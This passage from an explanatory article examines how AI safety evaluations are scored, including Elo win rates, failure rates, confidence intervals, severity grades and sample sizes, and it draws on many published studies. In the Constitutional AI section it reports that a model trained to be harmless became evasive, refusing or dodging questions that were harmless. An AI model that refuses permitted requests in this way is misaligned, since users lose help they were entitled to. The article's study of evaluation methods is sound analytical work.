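Judges' preferences matter more in tests where many answers are unsafe, and there is some evidence that people dislike caution. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users may prefer an incorrect answer to a refusal. Models trained on people's choices can pick up a similar preference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) tested models that Anthropic had trained to predict which answer people would choose. In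 one pair about US presidential elections, the better answer was an admission of not knowing, while the worse one was detailed and subtly wrong. The models scored the wrong answer much higher.

People's reactions also depend on how a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Responses that gave general information but left out actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Both kinds of response can withhold the dangerous part, so a vote between them may reflect tact more than safety.

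Scoring each answer separately can still mix safety with tact. The rating guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gave a refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offered a useful next step or tried to reduce the harm, and reserved scores of 2 and 3 for thorough, well-reasoned responses. A model that politely declined every dangerous request in one sentence would therefore score badly on harmlessness even though it never helped anyone do harm.

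### Harmlessness as an Elo score

Several papers from 2022 and 2023 on training models reported a harmlessness Elo score. Bai and colleagues had paid workers chat with two models at once and pick one of the two replies at each turn, then fitted Elo scores to the resulting win rates. To collect harmlessness data for training, they asked workers to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful reply. Workers could also mark how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. So a slightly rude reply and a reply with a workable plan for a bank robbery could each count as a single loss.

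Anthropic's workers had been rewarding models for evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For its next paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic told them to prefer the less evasive reply when both were similarly harmless. As a result, the harmlessness Elo score measured harm in some comparisons and openness in the rest.

The researchers also had a measure of harm that didn't require comparing one model's responses with another's. In earlier tests, workers had tried to bait a single model into saying something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a language model to predict that rating and used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 prompts.

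Late in training, a model trained only to be helpful and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless each lost harmlessness Elo points. Predicted harmfulness rose for the first model but kept falling for the second. The researchers suspect that the second model became more evasive and lost comparisons in which both replies were harmless. Anyone who saw only the Elo scores would have thought that both models were becoming more harmful. The harmfulness scores are also imperfect, because workers may apply different personal standards on a scale from 0 to 4.

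Anthropic kept using crowdworkers' choices to calculate harmlessness Elo scores in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reported a 22-point difference in harmlessness between two models, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models, and described it as only just statistically significant. A 22-point lead corresponds to a 53% win rate, which could result from the losing model giving a few dangerous answers or many slightly brusque ones.

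*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reported both harmlessness Elo scores and failure rates, so the two can be compared. After three rounds of training a small open model, Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful answers on the paper's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model's harmlessness score rose by 238 Elo points in human comparisons.

To see how much of an Elo gap comes from failure rates, suppose judges always prefer a safe answer to a harmful one and call everything else a tie. Then

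win rate = 50% + (opponent's failure rate − model's failure rate) / 2

For the Alpaca experiment, this gives a win rate of 75.3%, or a lead of 194 points. The measured lead was larger, probably because people also ranked pairs in which both answers were safe or both were harmful. If another round of training cut the failure rate from 2.45% to 0.245%, the new version would win 51.1% of comparisons with the old one and lead by only 8 points. The win rate depends on the difference between the failure rates, not their ratio, so once failures are rare, even a large proportional improvement barely changes it. For a model with a billion users, that 8-point lead could mean hundreds of thousands of harmful answers instead of millions.

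### Ranking harmful answers without ties

Judges who can't call a tie must rank even equally harmful answers. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had 17 pairs of students run the same prompts through three small open models. The students gave harmless outputs a 0 and ranked the harmful ones from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful). Their instructions did not allow ties between harmful outputs, "even when two outputs are close in harmfulness".

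The ranks therefore don't form a scale of harm. Suppose all three models respond to a prompt with almost identical crude jokes, which the students have to rank 1, 2 and 3. On another prompt, one model explains how to rob someone and the other two give harmless answers, so the robbery instructions can get a 1, the rank for the least harmful output. A joke barely worse than two others then has a higher harm number than the instructions. If the students order the jokes at random, the effect averages out over many prompts. If they consistently put the longest joke last, the model with the longest answers will look more harmful.

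A model's average rank also depends on the answers it is compared with. Over 984 prompts, StableLM 7B gave harmful answers 49% of the time, Mistral 7B 58%, and MPT 7B 61%. StableLM also had the best average rank, 0.804, but Mistral and MPT were almost tied at 1.013 and 1.014. When all three models gave harmful answers, Mistral's was most often ranked the worst. Atil and colleagues noticed that Mistral's answers were more detailed and sometimes included specific guidance for harmful acts.

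The study also asked larger models to rank the outputs. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, students agreed with experts at 0.66, and the best of the judge models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with them at 0.57. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the ban on ties, since two careful judges can easily rank near-identical answers differently. But the ban can't explain why people also labelled more answers harmful than the judge models did. All of the judge models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

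### What clinicians preferred

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study discussed here, tests whether experts' votes are a good guide to safety. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of 13 models by more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians used MOOVE, a platform for comparing AI models' answers to medical questions.

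Clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −2 means a severe failure, and −1 means notable problems, such as an answer that could mislead or that leaves out a key constraint. The study counts both scores as failures. Its table lists the failure rates next to Bradley–Terry preference scores, for which a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning a pairwise comparison.

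| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on heart traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
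| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, also has the highest rate of harmlessness failures. The formula predicts that it would win just 52% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its harmlessness failure rate is two and a half times Gemini's. The formula also predicts that GPT-OSS would win 79% of comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, although clinicians marked harmlessness failures in 18.0% of GPT-OSS's ratings and 6.8% of Llama's.

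Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures in a figure. Across the 12 rows of the table, however, the correlation between preference score and failure rate is about −0.06, which is close to no relationship, and using ranks gives about the same value.

The direction of the relationship is also unclear. If the −0.61 refers to preference strength, preferred models tend to fail less often, and clinicians' votes would be a moderately good guide to safety, contrary to the paper's title. If it refers to rank number, where 1 is the most preferred model, preferred models tend to fail more often. The table supports neither conclusion. With only 12 models, the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from roughly −0.61 to 0.53, so the data are consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction.

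The table also omits one of the 13 models, which might explain part of the discrepancy if that model was an outlier. A second table, which pools the models, also conflicts with the main one. It gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% for shorter prompts and 37% for longer ones, but no model in the main table exceeds 18.0%. Unless the missing model failed extremely often, the two tables must cover different data or count failures differently.

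The models also didn't answer the same questions, which is an even bigger limitation. Specialists chose models that suited their work, and only some models can interpret images. Clinicians found a harmlessness or accuracy failure in 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity), compared with 3.6% of answers about reproductive health. The five models tested on these traces had accuracy failure rates of 26% to 42%, while none of the other seven exceeded 18.4%. A model could therefore have a high failure rate because it got harder questions. Among the seven models that weren't tested on the traces, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is 0.22, but seven models are too few to establish a pattern. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the table to rank models by danger.

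### Why the votes carried so little information about safety

The individual votes avoid much of this problem because each one compares two answers to the same question. Complete data, including the same clinician's scores for both answers, were available for 5,168 comparisons. The preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in 4.0% of comparisons, and the same or lower in 46.0%. For accuracy, the figures were 2.1% and 39.0%. In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion.

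The 46.0% includes the 4.0%, so the two answers had the same harmlessness score in 42% of comparisons. The preferred answer scored higher in the remaining 54%. When a clinician gave the answers different harmlessness scores, the clinician preferred the safer one about 93% of the time (54 out of 58). Clinicians seldom preferred an answer they considered more harmful. More often, they saw no difference in harmlessness and chose for another reason, as the judge did with tone in the invented example.

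The 93% may be too favourable. A clinician who already likes an answer may score it higher on everything, which would inflate the agreement between votes and safety scores. Having separate groups of clinicians vote and score would avoid this. Complete data are also available for only about a fifth of the comparisons.

To find out what else influenced the votes, Elhassan and colleagues used three sets of differences between the answers to predict which one the clinician chose. They scored each set's predictions with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictions are no better than chance and 1 if they are perfect.

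| Differences used to predict the vote | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing or referring the user to urgent care | 0.0002 |
| All of them | 0.731 |

The study calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and concludes that they explain slightly more of the votes than safety does (0.588 versus 0.551). But these values add up to 1.139, far more than the 0.731 for everything together, so the two sets overlap heavily. For example, an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. Completeness is therefore more than presentation, and the small lead for surface features is weak evidence that clinicians valued style above safety.

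Refusals and referrals were rare and could explain only a few votes, so the near-zero value for them doesn't show that clinicians were indifferent to caution. Length is a more plausible source of bias. Winning answers tended to be longer, and clinicians marked about half of the longer answers as harmlessness failures, compared with 23% of the shorter ones. But the longer answers may have come from harder questions, which would also raise their failure rate.

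### Flipping votes that contradict the scores

Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. If a clinician prefers one answer but scores the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the method reverses the vote, then refits the Bradley–Terry scores. In their data, several models changed rank, and some that the researchers describe as more conservative moved up. They caution that the new order also depends on which questions each model received.

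This method corrects votes for the less safe answer, but it doesn't change how a win rate adds up votes. In the 1,000-prompt example, the judge picks the safe answer all 20 times, so the method has no votes to correct. A still wins 54.1% of comparisons despite giving nine times as many dangerous answers. In the clinicians' complete data, the method would reverse at most about 6% of votes, and the many votes between equally harmless answers would count as before.

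### Asking only about safety

Pairwise comparison can still detect subtle differences in safety well if the evaluator asks about safety specifically. Dai and colleagues had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Workers agreed with one another 66.5% of the time on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference on another set of comparisons. The narrower question seems to have made the judgments somewhat more consistent.

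Comparisons can also reveal differences that a label of "safe" or "unsafe" would miss. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers wrote 217 pairs of replies, mostly to test subtle judgments about harm. In some pairs, the worse reply was merely evasive, while the better one was harmless and helpful. A judge could label both replies safe, but comparing them lets the judge say which handles the situation better. Comparisons also reduce the effect of personal standards, which the researchers worried about in their 0-to-4 ratings.

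Results from models trained to resist harmful requests show how hard it is to interpret such differences. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's harmlessness with that of the original model. One version of Mistral-7B won 80.0% of comparisons and another won 76.7%, but an automatic classifier judged the first version's answers unsafe almost twice as often (1.30% against 0.69%). Two versions of Llama-3-8B had the same unsafe rate, 1.34%, but win rates of 56.7% and 52.5%. GPT-4o may have noticed differences that the classifier missed. But the win rates come from only 60 prompts, so the Mistral versions differ by two prompts, and chance could easily explain both results.

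Suppose the judge in the invented example considers only safety and can call a tie. B then wins 18 comparisons, A wins 2 and the other 980 are ties. The ranking is now correct, but with ties counted as half wins, B's win rate is 50.8%, a lead of only 6 Elo points. If the evaluator drops the ties, B wins 90% and leads by 382 points. This makes the safety difference easy to see, but B would also win 90% if the 20 dangerous answers had come from a million prompts instead of a thousand.

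## Reporting failure rates and severity instead of a safety ranking

An evaluator who counted dangerous answers in the 1,000-prompt example, instead of votes, could publish this table.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 18 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 95% interval | 1.1% to 2.8% | 0.05% to 0.7% |
| Prompts on which only this model failed | 18 | 2 |

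A's failure rate is 1.6 percentage points higher than B's (95% interval 0.7 to 2.5), or nine times as high (2 to 39). The ratio is much less certain than the difference because B failed only twice. One more failure by B would lower the ratio to 6, and one fewer would raise it to 18.

The intervals for the two rates come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also uses it for unsafe answers. The more familiar plus-or-minus formula is unreliable when failures are rare, and would put the lower end of B's interval at an impossible −0.08%.

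The last row contains everything McNemar's test needs. If two models were equally safe, 20 prompts on which only one of them failed would split 18 to 2 or more unevenly in about one in 2,500 tests. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) compared seven models in pairs this way. Developers should also read the prompts, since 18 failures on drug doses call for a different fix from 18 unrelated ones.

A model can answer the same prompt safely once and dangerously the next time, so some prompts may end up on a list of failures by chance. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of its 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. One answer per prompt can still give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but an evaluator who wants to know which prompts a model fails on should collect several answers to each.

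The table also has to state the denominator of each failure rate. Suppose a cautious model refuses 900 of 1,000 prompts and gives 5 unsafe answers to the rest, while a more open model refuses 100 and gives 9 unsafe answers. The cautious model has a lower failure rate across all prompts (0.5% against 0.9%) but a higher one across the prompts it answered (5% against 1%). An evaluator can publish both rates, along with the share of prompts each model answered.

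### Why rare failures need both a difference and a ratio

Here are three invented pairs of models.

| Failure rates | Difference | Ratio | Extra failures per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.2% and 40.0% | 0.2 points | 1.005 | 2,000 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 0.2 points | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.0004% and 0.0002% | 0.0002 points | 2 | 2 |

A buyer deciding whether to pay more for the safer model needs the difference in failure rates, which gives the number of failures switching would prevent. A headline could accurately call one model "twice as dangerous" in both the second and third rows, but switching prevents 2,000 failures per million answers in one row and 2 in the other.

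The ratio is more useful to a developer testing a new training method, because a drop from 0.4% to 0.2% halves the failure rate, while a drop from 40.2% to 40.0% hardly changes it. The ratio can also reveal differences between models that look equally good. On one type of grade-school mathematics problem in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. Both are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails about 2.4 times as often.

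Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for publishing trial results, recommends giving both the ratio and the absolute difference. Ratios tend to vary less between groups with different underlying risks, but alone they can make an effect look too large when the outcome is rare. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found both figures in only 8–20% of trial reports.

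Safety tests often use deliberately difficult prompts, so failure rates are much lower in ordinary use. If two models fail on 4% and 2% of the difficult prompts, the gap between them in ordinary use is probably smaller than two percentage points. The weaker model might still fail about twice as often, but this is an assumption, since the models may have different weaknesses.

### How many prompts it takes

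Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates, p and q, at the usual 5% significance level. With separate prompts for each model, the number needed per model is about

prompts = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Failure rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 |
| 0.02% and 0.04% | 118,000 |

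Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% takes about 11,700 prompts, which would produce roughly 23 failures by one model and 47 by the other. The test requires about that many failures however rare they are, so if both rates were ten times lower, it would take ten times as many prompts.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the less safe model fails on every prompt that the safer one fails on, their results differ on only 0.2% of prompts, the less safe model is always the one that fails on those, and about 4,000 prompts are enough. If the models never fail on the same prompt, sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

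An evaluator who wants separate results for each language or topic needs enough prompts in each. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) calculates that, when the normal error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 cases per language to detect a language with an error rate 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point gap. Many safety tests are smaller. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 25 prompts for each of ten topics. A model that passes 20 of 25 has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 91%. The overall scores, based on 250 prompts, ran from 52.4% to 86.2%. That range is too wide to be due to chance, but many models with similar scores could easily swap ranks if the test were repeated with new prompts.

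A model that never fails in a test may still have a low failure rate above zero. After 2,000 answers without a failure, the 95% interval for the failure rate still reaches 0.18%. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had this problem with a small model they had trained to write more secure code. In one task, 2,000 runs typically produced no failures before or after the training, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Measuring the failure rate by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

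One proposed method needs fewer samples than counting failures directly. It shifts the model's token probabilities in the opposite direction to the safety training until failures become common, measures the failure rate there, and uses it to estimate the original model's rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates. That is accurate enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not 0.2% from 0.4%. The method also needs token probabilities from the model before and after safety training, which outsiders can't get for most closed models.

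Developers can use real conversations to estimate failure rates in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with a new model's answers in place of the old ones. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and occasionally by much more. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

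### OpenAI's safe-completions study

In August 2025, OpenAI published a study that measured the same models by failure rate, severity and human comparison. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, tested a change in safety training. OpenAI had taught earlier models to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. The new method rewards the answer itself:

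reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a severe violation gets 0 for safety. A model can therefore earn a reward by giving general information without the dangerous details.

The researchers compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, two versions of a model differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training but also differed in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a judge model graded every answer safe or unsafe. (Four answers to one prompt tend to fail together, so they carry less information than answers to four different prompts.)

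GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 points higher than o3's when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points higher when it was malicious. In the controlled pair, the new training improved safety when intent was unclear but made little difference otherwise.

A judge model then graded severity as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. Unsafe answers from models with the new training were generally less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

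Those percentages are shares of unsafe answers only, so they can fall even when severe answers become more common. If an old model gives 10 unsafe answers per 1,000, of which 4 are severe, and a new one gives 20, of which 5 are severe, the severe share falls from 40% to 25%. This didn't happen with the biological prompts, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers. The study's appendix avoids the problem more generally by showing severity as a share of all answers, and severity still falls.

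The failure rate and the severity grades moved in opposite directions for one group of requests, malicious ones about illegal activity. In the controlled pair, the new training made failures on these requests slightly more common but less severe. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild.

For the human evaluation, three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They gave each answer a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), using their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy. They also said which answer was more helpful and which better balanced helpfulness and safety.

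| Reviewers' results | Controlled pair, old → new training | o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 or 1 | 13% → 10% | 15% → 10% |
| Scored 0 | Down by 33% | Down by 50% |
| Average safety score | 2.51 → 2.57 | 2.46 → 2.59 |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |

The new training did better on every measure, but the improvement looks much larger on some than on others. GPT-5 Thinking's average safety score is only 0.13 points higher on a three-point scale, but it gave half as many answers that reviewers considered clearly unsafe. The averages are close because most answers from both models were safe.

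Reviewers also preferred the new models on balance, but this is weak evidence about safety, because the same models won easily on helpfulness and reviewers could have chosen them for that reason alone. Reviewers weren't asked which of the two answers was safer, so the separate safety scores are the only human evidence on that question.

### Comparing the answer with the prompt

A mildly harmful answer may be a success if the user asked for something much worse. To measure this, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft had people grade both prompts and responses as safe, low, medium or high in severity in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, violence, hate and self-harm, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with content filters turned off.

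The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3% (95% interval 2.4% to 4.3%). The counts in the study imply that 364 of the 447 equally severe responses were safe answers to safe prompts, and the other 83 matched the severity of a harmful prompt. The less severe responses include 18 that were still harmful. In all, 141 responses were harmful, 95 of them at low severity, 39 at medium and 7 at high.

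A response that is more severe than its prompt also isn't always a mistake. In one example, the user wrote that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture, and the model explained how it crushed people's fingers. Annotators graded the prompt safe and the response medium for violence, though a history teacher might have given the same answer. Of the 40 responses that were more severe than the prompt, 32 followed safe prompts, and 29 of those 32 responses were of low severity.

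The other eight responses made an already harmful exchange worse, yet all got top marks for relevance. Many generic refusals got the lowest mark. A vote on overall quality could therefore favour the more harmful response.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether judge models could replace the human graders. GPT-5 did fairly well at grading prompts but poorly at grading responses. The human graders found 146 cases of harm in the responses, counting each category separately. GPT-5 caught 70 of these and flagged another 233 cases that people had graded safe, often because the response discussed a harmful subject for educational reasons. Its accuracy was 93%, lower than the 97% a grader would have scored by calling everything safe.

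A judge model can get the failure rate nearly right while flagging the wrong responses. DeepSeek V3.1's precision and recall imply that it raised about 121 flags, close to the human total of 146, but only about 47 matched harm that people had found. Evaluators should therefore check individual grades, as well as the total, against human labels. The result is also a reason for some caution about OpenAI's severity grades, which came from a different judge model with different instructions.

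We can't tell from the 1,250 prompts whether GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 is safer, because each model answered different ones. A separate test of the method on public data does allow a comparison, because six other models answered the same 600 prompts. Grok 4 had the highest share of harmful responses, 20.2%, and gpt-oss-120b the lowest, 8.0%. But GPT-4.1 had the lowest share of responses that were more severe than the prompt, 3.5% against 4.8% for gpt-oss-120b. That gap is small enough to be chance, and all these rates are doubtful because GPT-5, the grader, made errors when grading responses.

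### Scoring harm and comparing it

Judges can also compare how harmful two unsafe answers are. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models, mostly by asking them to prepare examples for testing safety classifiers. They then gave each model a harmfulness score:

harmfulness = ½ × average harm score + ½ × pairwise win rate

An automatic scorer rated each output from 0 to 1. For the win rate, GPT-4o mini chose the more harmful of two models' outputs, so a high win rate is bad. These comparisons matched each model against three opponents, using 10 outputs from each model in each category.

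The two halves correlated at only 0.41. Ma and colleagues treat this as a reason to combine them, so that a model must do badly on both to count as clearly harmful. But noise may partly explain the low correlation, since a category with about 30 comparisons has a 95% interval of roughly ±18 points.

The combined score is also hard to interpret. A model with an average harm score of 0.8 and a win rate of 40% gets 0.6, and so does a model with an average harm score of 0.6 and a win rate of 60%. Unlike the average harm score, the win rate also depends on the three opponents. OpenAI's human evaluation kept its safety scores and its comparisons separate, so readers can see each result on its own.

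HarmProfile measures how harmful a model's outputs are once it has failed, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. A model with a high harmfulness score could still be the safest choice if it almost never fails.

### Averages, disagreements and rare catastrophes

An average of severity grades, like an average of graded preferences, depends on the number assigned to each grade. Suppose two models, Willow and Rowan, each give 1,000 answers.

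| | Willow | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity failures | 20 | 0 |
| High-severity failures | 0 | 5 |
| Total if low = 1 and high = 3 | 20 | 15 |
| Total if low = 1 and high = 10 | 20 | 50 |

Rowan looks safer if a high-severity failure counts as fewer than four low-severity ones, and Willow looks safer if it counts as more than four.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid this choice by reporting the share of answers at or above each level of severity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) calls this share an exceedance probability. If one model has the lower share at every level, it also has the lower average score, whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, as long as they rise with severity. Willow and Rowan don't meet this condition, because Rowan fails less often overall but has severe failures more often. The evaluator then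 has to say how many mild failures are as bad as one severe failure.

Reporting every level also reduces the risk of setting a single threshold in the wrong place. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports a test in which a filter on an AI agent's tools cut the rate of successful attacks to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached level 4 on a graded scale.

Graders often disagree about severity, and even about whether an answer is harmful. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked people with disabilities to label 525 responses to prompts about disability. Two people labelled each one and disagreed 27% of the time. A fifth rater settled the disputes.

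| Harmful responses | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters agreed | 25.8% | 17.1% | 10.1% |
| All responses, disputes settled | 32.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% |

The models are in the same order in both rows, which supports using rankings, though these three models are fairly far apart. The difference between Llama and Phi stays at about 16 points, but the ratio falls from 2.6 to 2.0. Evaluators should publish results with and without the disputed answers, so that readers can see which figures depend on them.

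Average severity can hide a rare catastrophe, just as a win rate can. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers. One gives a single catastrophic answer, graded 3, and the other gives four mildly harmful answers, each graded 1. If all the other answers are graded 0, the average severities are 0.003 and 0.004, so the model with the catastrophic answer looks safer. *SHARP* (2026) instead averages the worst 5% of prompts, which usually reveals more about serious failures. In this example, the model with the catastrophic answer would still look safer, because the worst 50 answers from each model would average 0.06 and 0.08.

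The evaluator should therefore report catastrophic answers on their own line. One catastrophic answer in 1,000 gives a 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.56%, and none in 1,000 gives an interval of zero to about 0.4%. These intervals overlap so much that the test can't establish which model gives catastrophic answers more often. OpenAI points out that even a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in ten million. In a service with a billion conversations a day, that failure would occur about 100 times a day. OpenAI still relies on testers who deliberately try to provoke such failures.
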